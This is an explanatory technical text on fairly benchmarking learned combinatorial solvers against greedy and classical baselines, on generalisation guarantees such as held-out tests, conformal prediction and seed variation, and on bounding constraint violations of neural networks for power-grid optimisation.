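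If a choice of nodes includes both ends of an edge, dropping one end raises the loss by 1 for the lost node and lowers it by at least P for the removed penalties. Since P > 1, the loss falls overall, so the original choice was not a global minimiser. Every global minimiser is therefore an independent set. The loss of an independent set is minus its number of nodes, so the global minimisers are exactly the largest independent sets. At P = 1, a global minimiser need not be an independent set. For two nodes joined by an edge, choosing both gives a loss of −2 + 1 = −1, the same as choosing one.

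Gradient descent needs values that change smoothly, so each xᵢ may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A network can be built to output only values in this range, so its weights need no constraints. The wider range adds no new global minimisers when P is above 1. With the other values fixed, the loss is linear in xᵢ with slope −1 + P·(sum of the neighbours' values). At a global minimiser this slope must be zero for any fractional xᵢ, so that xᵢ can move to 0 or 1 without changing the loss. If we move all but one of the fractional values this way, one at a time, the neighbours of the last one add up to a whole number k. Its slope is then Pk − 1, which cannot be zero when P is above 1. Moving it in one direction would lower the loss, so the original point could not have been a global minimiser.

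### Where descent can stop

An independent set is maximal if no other node can be added while keeping it independent. For P above 1, every maximal independent set is a local minimum of the loss. A chosen node has no chosen neighbours, so the slope of the loss with respect to its value is −1, and lowering that value from 1 raises the loss. Any other node has at least one chosen neighbour, so the slope is at least P − 1, and raising its value from 0 also raises the loss.

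A star graph, in which nine leaves connect only to the centre, shows how bad a local minimum can be. The nine leaves form the largest independent set, with a loss of −9. The centre alone is also a maximal independent set, with a loss of −1. With P = 2, it is a local minimum because switching on a leaf or switching off the centre raises the loss to 0.

Suppose the centre starts at 0.9 and each leaf at 0.02, the step size is 0.1, and a projection after each step keeps every value between 0 and 1. Descent reaches the centre alone after two steps and stays there, so it converges without finding the answer. If all ten values start at 0.5, it converges after six steps to the nine leaves, which are the answer.

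Sun, Alkhouri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Differentiable Repairability & Mutations for Scalable Combinatorial Optimization* that, in any graph, gradient steps never leave a maximal set, even if removing one node and adding two would enlarge it.

If no node has more than Δ edges, convergence to a maximal set guarantees at least 1/Δ of the maximum size, because each chosen node blocks at most Δ nodes of a largest set. This bound cannot be improved. On the star, where Δ = 9, a run can converge to a set only a ninth of the maximum size, even though the reformulation is exact.

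### What is proved for the greedy rule

The minimum-degree greedy rule takes a node with the fewest edges, deletes it and its neighbours, and repeats. On the star it takes a leaf, which deletes the centre, and then takes the other eight leaves. According to *Approximation Ratio of the Min-Degree Greedy Algorithm for Maximum Independent Set* (2024), it always finds at least 3/(Δ + 2) of the maximum, however it breaks ties. For Δ = 9 this is 27%, compared with 11% for an arbitrary maximal set. On interval graphs, where nodes are time slots and edges join overlapping slots, the guarantee is two thirds.

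Greedy also does badly on some graphs. Suppose node A has edges to ten B nodes, which have no edges to each other. Each B node also has an edge to every one of ten C nodes, and every pair of C nodes shares an edge. A has the fewest edges, so greedy takes it first, which rules out all ten B nodes and leaves room for only one C node. Greedy therefore finds two nodes, when it could have taken all ten B nodes. Better tie-breaking doesn't fix this in general, because *Ultimate greedy approximation of independent sets in subcubic graphs* (2020) constructs graphs on which every way of breaking ties gets only about 3/(Δ + 1) of the maximum, where Δ is the largest number of edges at any node.

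Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, note that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the maximum on all graphs unless P = NP, in which case every NP-complete problem would have a fast algorithm. If P ≠ NP, no fast method, learned or classical, can guarantee even 1% of the maximum. We therefore mostly need experiments to find out which method is better on the graphs that people actually have.

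### The dispute over a graph neural network

A graph neural network computes a value for each node by repeatedly combining information from the node's neighbours. Schuetz and his co-authors at Amazon used one to minimise the loss above with P = 2. They used no training examples and trained a new network for each graph. They then rounded each value to 0 or 1, and if both ends of an edge were selected, they dropped one.

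They concluded that their solver "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and scales to millions of variables. For this problem, they tested it on random graphs in which every node has the same number of edges, either 3 or 5. On the largest graphs, the size of their sets reached about 92% of a theoretical upper bound for degree 3 and 88% for degree 5. The only rival algorithm they ran on this problem was Boppana–Halldórsson, which was so slow that they used it only on graphs of up to a few hundred nodes.

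Without a second method, 88% is hard to interpret. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, supplied one by running minimum-degree greedy on the same kinds of graph. At degree 5 its sets were 6% larger than the network's. At a million nodes it was more than 10,000 times faster, on a laptop. Classical search methods did better still:

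| Method | Share of upper bound, degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network, original version | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Minimum-degree greedy | about 0.95 | about 0.93 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Estimated true maximum | 0.990 | 0.987 |

The last row comes from a non-rigorous method in statistical physics. If it is right, simulated annealing comes within 1% of the maximum, and these graphs are too easy to be a good test. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi propose random graphs of degree above 16, where the large independent sets are thought to split into separate clusters that are hard to move between.

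Schuetz and colleagues' *Reply* (2023) objects that sparse graphs suit greedy algorithms and that real networks look quite different. It cites the original paper's results on a different problem, maximum cut, where the neural network typically came within about 1% of the best published results. It also cites later work on graph colouring, where the neural network could beat greedy algorithms on dense graphs. With a different type of layer and P = 10, the neural network matched the greedy algorithm at degree 3 but fell slightly short of it at degree 5.

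The complaint about sparse graphs is partly fair, but Schuetz and colleagues chose those graphs themselves and based part of their claim about existing solvers on them. Even after an improvement that lets it match the greedy algorithm, the network still performs well below simulated annealing. In their reply, they also write that "we do not claim to outperform all heuristics", which is much more modest than their original conclusion.

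According to the reply, an inefficient check for broken constraints took up much of the network's original running time. With a simpler check, the running time grows as about n^0.8 for n nodes, against n^1.15 for greedy, so the network must eventually become faster as graphs grow. But if the improved network were still 100 times slower than greedy at a million nodes, it would catch up only on graphs about 500,000 times larger.

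### A wider benchmark

Testing one solver on two kinds of graph gives little evidence about a whole approach. In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) compared greedy with eight other methods, some newer and some older. ReduMIS, the strongest classical solver they tested, combines greedy choices with local search and reductions. Local search swaps nodes in and out of a set, and reductions shrink the graph. One standard reduction always accepts a node with a single neighbour, which is enough to solve the star.

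The comparison used two collections of real networks and three types of synthetic graph, namely random graphs with edges placed at random, growing graphs that attach new nodes to well-connected old ones, and "RB" graphs built to be hard. Results were averaged across 8 graphs for each setting of the random and growing types, and across 100 graphs for each real collection. Greedy, ReduMIS and a simpler relative of ReduMIS ran on a single processor thread for up to 24 hours. The other six methods ran on powerful graphics processors for up to 96 hours, including any training. Each learned method trained on 4,000 graphs of the type it was tested on, and both greedy and the learned methods could keep the best of 20 attempts. If anything, these conditions favour the learned methods.

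The table gives the average set size for five of the methods. iSCO searches by random sampling on a graphics processor, without any learning. PCQO runs gradient descent on a quadratic loss like the one above but with an extra term. LwD uses reinforcement learning to learn which nodes to add.

| Graphs | Greedy | ReduMIS | iSCO | PCQO | LwD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 nodes, average degree 10 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.4 |
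| Random, 1,000 nodes, average degree 100 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 60.1 | 63.9 |
| Random, 10,000 nodes, average degree 100 | 614 | 671 | no result | 543 | no result |
| RB, 800–1,200 nodes | 39.2 | 43.0 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 32.6 |
| Growing, 3,000 nodes, 500 edges per new node | 141 | 500 | no result | 491 | no result |
| Reddit discussions, about 500 nodes | 350.7 | 350.7 | 350.7 | 344.5 | 350.7 |

On the random graphs with 10,000 nodes, gradient descent found sets 12% smaller than the greedy algorithm's and 19% smaller than ReduMIS's. The gap was small on small or sparse graphs and widened as the graphs became larger and denser. On the larger RB graphs, all four learned methods in the benchmark did worse than the greedy algorithm.

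There are exceptions. iSCO stayed close to ReduMIS wherever it fitted into memory, and was slightly ahead on a few small graphs. The Reddit graphs are so sparse that nearly every method gives the same answer. On the growing graphs in the table, greedy fails badly, while gradient descent almost matches ReduMIS. Those graphs start from 500 nodes with no edges between them, which form the largest independent set. Later nodes attach heavily to these 500, so greedy, which picks nodes with few edges first, passes them over.

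PCQO's figures also depend on tuning. Its default settings gave poor results on most of the graphs, so Wu and colleagues tried 15 combinations of step size and penalty weight for each type and size of graph, within the range its inventors suggest. They acknowledge that a longer search might do better. The 543 therefore comes from one version of gradient descent after a modest search, and may not be the best result the loss allows. Still, needing a new search for each kind of graph makes the method harder to use.

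Wu and colleagues also looked for the causes of the gap. One of the learned methods, LTFT, picks one node at a time. On most of the denser random graphs, it picked a node with the fewest edges in over 85% of its steps, so its computationally intensive training had largely reproduced the greedy rule. To test a different explanation, they added a local search that removes one node wherever two can replace it, which is the move gradient descent cannot make on the star. On random graphs with 3,000 nodes and average degree 30, this raised PCQO's average from 464 to 470, while ReduMIS found 493. Missing these swaps therefore explains only about a fifth of that gap.

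Theory would have been a poor substitute for these experiments. In random graphs with n nodes and a large average degree d, the largest independent set has about 2n·ln(d)/d nodes, and theorists conjecture that no fast algorithm can do much better than half of that. For 10,000 nodes and degree 100, half is about 461 nodes, and greedy, gradient descent and ReduMIS all find larger sets. This does not refute the conjecture, which concerns graphs far larger than any in use. A related theorem in the original paper assumes a degree above e²⁰, or about 485 million.

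### Learned methods that do better

*Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports a learned method that slightly outperforms ReduMIS on dense random graphs. One network selects which nodes to merge into clusters, and a second selects a few partial solutions to keep for each cluster. A conventional search then solves the much smaller problem that remains. Removing either network made the results worse, so the learning contributes to the method's performance.

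Chen and Li's method has a small advantage over ReduMIS. On 50 graphs with 1,000 nodes, it found an average of 21.28 nodes against 21.14, or seven extra nodes in total. On graphs with 2,000 nodes, the averages were 23.32 and 23.14. ReduMIS was ahead on the sparsest graphs, with 91.56 against 90.20. Chen and Li limited the search time of ReduMIS to match their own method, which took 13 seconds per graph at 1,000 nodes. They didn't count the time spent training their networks. The results compare what each method finds within seconds, and ReduMIS might catch up if it ran for an hour.

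Sun and colleagues use gradient descent, but whenever it gets stuck in a local minimum, their method sets a random share of the values to zero and restarts from there. They report that it either finds better solutions than leading classical solvers or finds solutions faster, especially on large graphs, in tests with up to 40,000 nodes and 640 million edges. This is a weaker claim than finding better solutions in equal time, but the resets do address the failure in the star example. The method doesn't learn from examples, so its success would be evidence for gradient-based search and not for trained networks.

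### Choosing a fair baseline

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi call the greedy algorithm a "minimal benchmark" that any new algorithm must beat to be taken seriously. The greedy algorithm is easy to program, and comparing the original graph neural network with it would have exposed the network's weakness before publication. A fair comparison also needs the strongest specialised solver for the problem. On the growing graphs, a developer could truthfully report sets more than three times as large as the greedy algorithm's, even though ReduMIS finds larger ones.

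If the inputs have a known structure, the comparison should include an algorithm for that structure. On interval graphs, always taking the slot that ends first gives a largest independent set, so a network for that task can at best match it. *SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, using graphs that encode systems of equations about odd and even sums. The nodes of the largest graph fall into 999 groups of four, with edges between all the nodes in a group, so an independent set can have at most 999 nodes. By construction, one of that size exists. Thirteen solver configurations, including ReduMIS, ran for eight hours each, and the best found a set of 984 nodes. An algorithm that recognises the equations and solves them by elimination found a set of 999 in under 0.08 seconds. Even a good specialised solver can be far from what is possible, and several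 solvers may all be wrong even when they agree.

Known optima or proved upper bounds show how much room for improvement is left, while a comparison between two methods shows only which is better. Both are necessary, because without the comparison a reader could mistake the original paper's 88% for a good result, when simulated annealing had already reached 98% on such graphs.

All methods should solve the same graphs. *Neural Tractability via Structure* (2025) runs some of its solvers on newly generated graphs and others on older ones, and warns readers against using its results to rank solvers across the two sets. Each method should also get the same number of attempts, because the best of 20 will usually beat a single attempt by an equally good method. A developer who tunes a new method for weeks and runs the established algorithms on default settings is partly measuring the tuning. Tuning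 should use different graphs from the final test.

Running time needs the most care. A single time limit can favour either method, so a developer should report the quality at several limits, including one long enough for the competing algorithm to stop improving. Training time counts too, but the time saved over many uses can make up for it. Suppose training takes 96 hours, after which the network needs one minute per graph and a classical solver needs an hour to find sets of the same size. The network saves time overall from the 98th graph onwards. This could justify a learned method that only matches the solver's quality for a company that schedules thousands of similar jobs every day, but the classical solver is clearly the better choice for someone with ten graphs.

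## Testing on new data and across repeated training runs

A method that beats established algorithms on one set of problems may do worse on the next. The training loss measures only how well a model fits examples it has already seen, so it is a poor guide to generalisation, which is performance on data not used in training. Repeating the training also produces a different model, which may not behave like the first.

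### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested what successful training implies about new data. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and gave every photograph a random label. A photograph of a cat might be labelled as a truck, and nothing in one picture could help predict the label of another. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. They kept the same networks, optimiser and step sizes as for the true labels.

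| Training data | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels by only a small constant factor, though Zhang and colleagues had expected it to fail or slow down substantially. Once the network began to fit the random labels, it converged quickly. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. The final training accuracy on CIFAR10 alone would therefore not have shown whether a network was useful.

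The experiment ruled out several explanations of why large networks generalise. One relied on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A class that fits them perfectly gets the highest possible value, so the resulting limit on the error is trivial. Another relied on uniform stability, which measures how little the trained model changes when one example is replaced. This measure ignores the labels, so it can't explain why true and random labels lead to such different results.

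Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, was a third candidate. Random cropping of the images and a preference for small weights raised accuracy on new CIFAR10 images from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalised well without either technique.

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, summarise the lesson that we may learn "nothing at all" about unseen examples from training performance. The slides for the MIT course *Statistical Learning Theory and Applications* dispute part of this. They argue that the training loss predicts the test loss quite well after one rescales the network's weights to a standard size, for random labels as well as true ones. If so, the training data contain useful evidence that the ordinary loss curve doesn't show. The slides concede that the classical bounds are very loose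 and that nobody can yet predict how a trained network's complexity depends on its design and optimiser.

### Guarantees computed from training data

A generalisation bound is a statistical guarantee that limits the error on new data. One of the simplest applies to a model that a code, fixed before anyone sees the data, can describe in C bits. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples,

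true error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the data by luck. The small network in the CIFAR10 experiment has 1,649,402 parameters. At 32 bits each and δ = 0.05, the bound on its error is about 1,900%. Researchers call a bound above 100% vacuous. If the network could be compressed to 1,000 bits without losing accuracy, the second term would be only 8.3 percentage points.

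Compression also distinguishes true labels from random ones. Reproducing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, because the labels contain no pattern. The error bound for a network that has memorised them is therefore over 100%.

Since 2017 researchers have used this idea and related ones to obtain non-vacuous bounds, first for a small network that classifies handwritten digits and later for language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that the language-model bounds hold for compressed versions of the models and may not hold for the originals.

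Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, avoid this problem with a second, simpler model that has a good error bound. They count how often the two models disagree on unlabelled data. The original model can be wrong only where the second model is wrong or the two disagree, so adding the bounds on these two rates gives a bound on its error. For a CIFAR10 classifier with a measured error of 5.84%, their best bound was 17.36%, with 99% confidence. An older bound based on the size of the weights was 3.8 × 10²¹%. However, the 17.36% bound came from training the second model on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest. The best of the other versions gave 28.13%.

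For language models, the usual measure is the loss on the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) work through a typical case in which the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and their bound adds about 1.8, for a total of about 3.8. Random guessing would give about 11, so the bound is informative. It covers only a compressed model's choice of single tokens in contexts from the training data, so we can infer little from it directly about whole answers.

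*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a much looser bound for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, the bound was 14.84 and random guessing gives 15.62. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from random guessing.

The closest match between bound and measurement comes from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and database queries. They trained a large update to the weights, then a far smaller one to imitate it, which kept 84–97% of the larger update's performance. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and 9–51%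 above that of the model before fine-tuning. The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the training questions, and that the original model was fixed before anyone drew the training questions. It would not follow if the model had already seen them.

The MIT slides call generalisation bounds "quantitatively meaningless" because testing on unused data is easier and gives a better estimate. Given the newest results, "meaningless" is too strong, but testing on unused data is still sound advice. Zhu and colleagues used about 440,000 to 2.5 million questions per domain. Setting aside fewer than 20,000 of them gives a tighter guarantee without compression.

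### What a held-out test set guarantees

A held-out test set is a sample that developers keep away from training. Let p be the model's true error rate and p̂ its error rate on n test examples. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40)/(2ε²). With ε = 0.01, this is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 examples. If a model gets 3% of them wrong, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 2% and 4%. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 percentage points requires about 1.8 million examples.

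The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters, whether training converged, or what it converged to. But the test examples must be independent, come from the population in which people will use the model, and have played no part in choosing the model.

Test results can fail to be independent even in a large dataset. Suppose 18,400 X-rays come from only 500 patients, and the model is either right or wrong on all the images of a given patient. The test then contains 500 independent results, and the margin of error is about 6 points instead of 1.

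Reusing the test set breaks the third condition. Bazinet and colleagues note that the measured error is a biased estimate once the choice of model depends on the same data. If 1,000 models guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes–no questions, each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 55%. Someone who knows all the scores can get a higher score by reversing the answers of every model that scored below 50% and letting all 1,000 vote. The combined model scores about 79% on this test but still 50% on new questions.

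If a developer names k models in advance and tests all of them, replacing the 2 in Hoeffding's inequality with 2k makes the bound hold for all of them at once. For 1,000 models and 18,400 examples, the margin grows only from 1 percentage point to 1.7. This correction does not apply to the voting scheme, because nobody could have named the combined model before seeing the scores.

A milder form of reuse, choosing when to stop training by checking accuracy on the test set, is common. In one ImageNet run by Zhang and colleagues, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% during training and ended at 59.80%. They describe the higher figure only as a potential gain from stopping early. To claim that gain, they would have had to choose the stopping point on one test set and measure accuracy on another.

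A change in the data breaks the second condition, and a larger test set doesn't help. Suppose a model gets 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard cases wrong. If 10% of cases are hard, its error rate is 2.9%. If half are hard, its error rate is 10.5%, although the model is the same and the original measurement was correct. Zhu and colleagues show that labelled examples from the new population restore a Hoeffding-type guarantee if nobody used them to choose the model.

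### Conformal prediction

An error rate describes a model's answers as a whole. Conformal prediction instead gives each answer a margin, or a set of possible answers, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. For a model that predicts a dose, with a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Train the model and fix it.
2. Take 999 calibration examples that played no part in training, and compute the model's absolute error on each.
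3. Sort the 999 errors and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.4.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus 0.4. A prediction of 2.0 becomes the interval from 1.6 to 2.4.

The position is 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration patients, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. It is no larger than the 900th calibration error exactly when it is among the 900 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

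For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The method then reports every class whose score is at or below the threshold. The argument works for any model, including one whose training never converged, but a poor model produces intervals too wide or lists too long to be useful.

The 90% is an average over patients. If 90% of patients are adults and their intervals are right 96% of the time, the overall figure is still 90% even if children's intervals are right only 36% of the time. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this if there are enough examples of each. The same fix can't be applied to each individual patient, because a patient's exact measurements usually won't appear in the calibration data.

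The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 999 calibration examples, the true coverage of the finished procedure is usually between 88% and 92%. Like Hoeffding's, this guarantee fails if the population changes, because the new patient's error is then no longer equally likely to take each position in the ranking.

### Equal scores, different models

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models with equal test scores, differing only in their seeds, behave differently under stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the ordinary data in a way that matters when the model is used. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return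 many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently under stress tests.

The two-example problem from the first section can show how this happens if we record the input twice, as x₁ and x₂, and let the model predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training data x₁ always equals x₂, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights and is lowest whenever that sum is 1.8. The two weights also have the same gradient, so training never changes the difference between them. Gradient descent therefore reaches (0.9, 0.9) from (0, 0), but (2.4, −0.6) from (2, −1).

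Both runs converge to a global minimum, and the two models make the same prediction on every new example in which x₁ equals x₂. If one sensor fails and x₂ drops to zero while x₁ is 1, the first model predicts 0.9 and the second predicts 2.4. No held-out set from the original source would have revealed this difference.

In later work on language models, *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new training runs of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across most seeds, with some outliers. According to *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), two of the nine runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in their loss during training and ended with predictions that differed much more from the others'. A developer who picked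 three of those nine runs at random would have a 42% chance of missing both.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that models trained with different seeds first become more alike, then diverge sharply, and later slowly converge again. "Converge" here means that their predictions become more similar, not that their loss settles. Larger models converged again faster, and smaller ones never did. Agreement was also weaker on rare words than on common ones, so an average over all words can hide disagreement on technical terms or names.

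The effect of random seeds on a benchmark score depends on the task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error expected from a 1,000-question benchmark. With variation that large, a five-point difference between two training methods, each run once, could be due to the seeds alone. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for variation between runs because it applies only to a single finished model.

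*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports more stable results from three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, or about one percentage point of accuracy for models well above chance. In a tenth of the cases, the gap was at least 0.16, or about eight points. Most individual findings therefore varied little between seeds, but anyone relying on a single one still had reason to repeat it.

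How much training runs appear to differ also depends on what is measured. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more across three random seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds that scores for a whole test set don't show changes in individual answers. If two training runs each produce a model that is right about 90% of 1,000 people, the two models may be wrong about the same 100 people or about entirely different ones. If the errors don't overlap, replacing one model with the other would change the outcome for 200 people without changing the score.

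### A test plan

Suppose a hospital requires an error rate of at most 5% in ordinary use, and at most 12% on images from a new type of scanner. A developer could test a learned classifier as follows:

1. Write down both limits, the population, the sample sizes, the seeds and the rules for rejection before testing anything. Choose the stress tests by asking what is likely to change in use, and which inputs always occurred together in training but may come apart.
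2. Train the model with at least five seeds and freeze all five results. Make every choice of settings and stopping point on separate validation data.
3. Collect fresh test data, with one image per patient, and keep them from the people who train the model. Here there are 18,400 ordinary images and 2,000 from the new scanner.
4. Test every model once on both sets. Five models and two sets make ten comparisons, so use 20 instead of 2 in Hoeffding's inequality. The margins are then 1.3 points for the ordinary images and 3.9 points for the new scanner.
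5. Report the result for each seed, including the worst, and break it down by patient group. If the model gives conformal intervals, check their coverage in each group as well.

Suppose the five models have error rates between 3.3% and 3.6% on the ordinary images. Adding the margin gives at most 4.9%, so all five pass. On the new scanner, four have error rates of 6% or 7% and the fifth has 19%. The four pass because adding the margin gives at most 10.9%, but the fifth fails even if we subtract the margin from its error rate.

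The hospital should reject the training procedure, because the next retraining could produce another model like the fifth. It could still accept one of the four frozen models, as long as any retrained version goes through the whole test again. Other results should also lead to rejection:

- The measured error plus the margin exceeds the limit. A measured 4.5% on the ordinary images would fail, because the true rate could be 5.8%. The developer may collect a larger fresh sample, but should not count this result as a pass.
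- The claimed advantage over an established algorithm is no larger than the spread between seeds.
- Someone used the test data to choose or adjust a model. The score is then invalid, however good it is.

After a rejection, the developer may study the failures and improve the method. The test data then become development data, so the next version needs a new test set.

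## Bounding how often and how badly constraints are broken

A model can pass the test plan in the previous section and still break a limit on rare inputs. If one such failure could do serious damage, the model's users need to know how often it could happen and how far the model could exceed the limit. Random tests can bound how often violations happen, and a proof about the trained network can bound how large they are. Power grids suit a comparison of the two approaches because engineers can write a grid's limits as formulas and researchers have tried both approaches on the same networks.

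### Why networks imitate grid solvers

A power grid consists of lines and the junctions between them, which engineers call buses. Many combinations of generator settings would usually meet the demand, and the operator wants the cheapest one that keeps the grid safe. Finding it is the AC optimal power flow problem (AC stands for alternating current). A solution must meet four kinds of constraint:

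- the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it;
- every voltage stays within a narrow band around its rated value;
- no line carries more than its rated flow, since it could overheat;
- every generator stays within its limits for active power, which does useful work, and for reactive power, which flows back and forth and supports the voltage.

The AC power flow equations multiply voltages together, which makes the optimal power flow problem non-convex and, in general, NP-hard. Operators of real-time markets therefore solve a simplified linear version. Its solutions never satisfy the full equations, according to *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026).

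These markets can need a new solution every five minutes, according to *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A conventional solver can often meet that deadline for a single case. In *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one took 24 seconds on a model of the Texas grid at normal load and 83 seconds after the load rose by less than 10%. A faster method is more useful when the operator wants to study thousands of cases, such as the failure of each line in turn. Solving 10,000 cases takes 22 hours at 8 seconds each, but 33 minutes at 0.2 seconds each.

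Researchers therefore train neural networks to imitate the solver. The network takes the demand at each bus as input and outputs generator settings or voltages. They usually add penalties to the loss for broken limits, which discourages violations but does not rule them out.

### What 5,000 clean tests show

Suppose a network breaks no limits in 5,000 independent tests. If its true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p = 0.06% and smaller when p is higher. We can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.06%.

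For n tests, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ ln(20)/n. Since ln(20) is almost exactly 3, the rate is at most about 3/n after n tests without a failure, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 5,000 tests, this bound is about 0.06%, while Hoeffding's inequality, which the previous section used for error rates, would give 1.7%. The rule of three is nearly thirty times tighter because it applies only when nothing failed.

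A network that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 a year. At a rate of 0.06%, about 63 of them would break a limit. The true number could be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 63. Bringing the bound below one violation a year would take about 315,000 tests with no failures. If one of the 5,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.095%, or 100 violations a year.

Like the error bounds in the previous section, this bound does not apply under new conditions, such as a heatwave that pushes demand above the tested range. Successive decisions also resemble each other, so the 63 violations might all fall within a few afternoons.

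The bound also covers only how often violations occur. Each of the 63 could be a voltage slightly outside its band or a line at twice its rating, and 5,000 tests without a violation give no information about how severe one would be.

Bhan and colleagues note that the feasible solutions may form separate regions with a gap between them, which can produce rare violations. Suppose an output may lie between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and the cheapest choice switches from −1 to 1 when demand passes a certain level. A neural network is a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from −1 to 1 and has to pass through the infeasible values in between. If it does so within 0.01% of the demand range, 5,000 tests drawn uniformly at random from the range have a 61% chance of missing the violation.

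### Bounding a small network by hand

Testing every combination of inputs is impossible even for small grids. The smallest grid in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) has 42 loads, each with an active and a reactive demand. Trying only the highest and lowest values of all 84 inputs would take 2⁸⁴ tests, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Verification instead computes a bound that holds for all inputs in a region.

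Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x + 0.5), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

The requirement is that y never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0, but a verifier has to establish this without trying every x.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Since x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 1.5 − 2 × 0 = 1.5. This bound is valid but loose, because h₁ reaches 1.5 only at x = 1, where h₂ is 1, not 0.

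Bound propagation with straight lines keeps track of how both units depend on x. Over this range, h₁ never rises above the line 0.75(x + 1), which joins the two ends of its graph. And h₂ never falls below the line ax, for any slope a between 0 and 1. Together these give

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − 2ax.

With a = 0 the right-hand side can reach 1.5, and with a = 1 it can reach 2. With a = 0.375 the terms in x cancel, so y is at most 0.75 for every x. The widely used method CROWN picks the slopes by a fixed rule, and its extension α-CROWN improves them by gradient descent.

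Even the best slope gives a bound of 0.75, which is too high to prove that y stays below 0.6. The bound is not evidence of a violation either, so the verifier returns "unknown".

Branch and bound resolves such cases by splitting them. If x is at most 0, then h₂ is 0 and the line above h₁ becomes 0.5(x + 1), so y is at most 0.5. If x is at least 0, both units are active and y = 0.5 − x, which is again at most 0.5. The requirement holds in both halves, so it is proved. If the limit had been 0.4, the verifier could have disproved the requirement by finding the counterexample x = 0.

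Given enough time, branch and bound always reaches a proof or a counterexample for a ReLU network. But each unit that may be on or off can double the number of cases. The smallest network that Giraud and colleagues tested had 225 hidden units, so there could be up to 5 × 10⁶⁷ cases. Good bounds remove most of them early, but a verifier with a time limit often still returns "unknown".

### Searching for the worst violation

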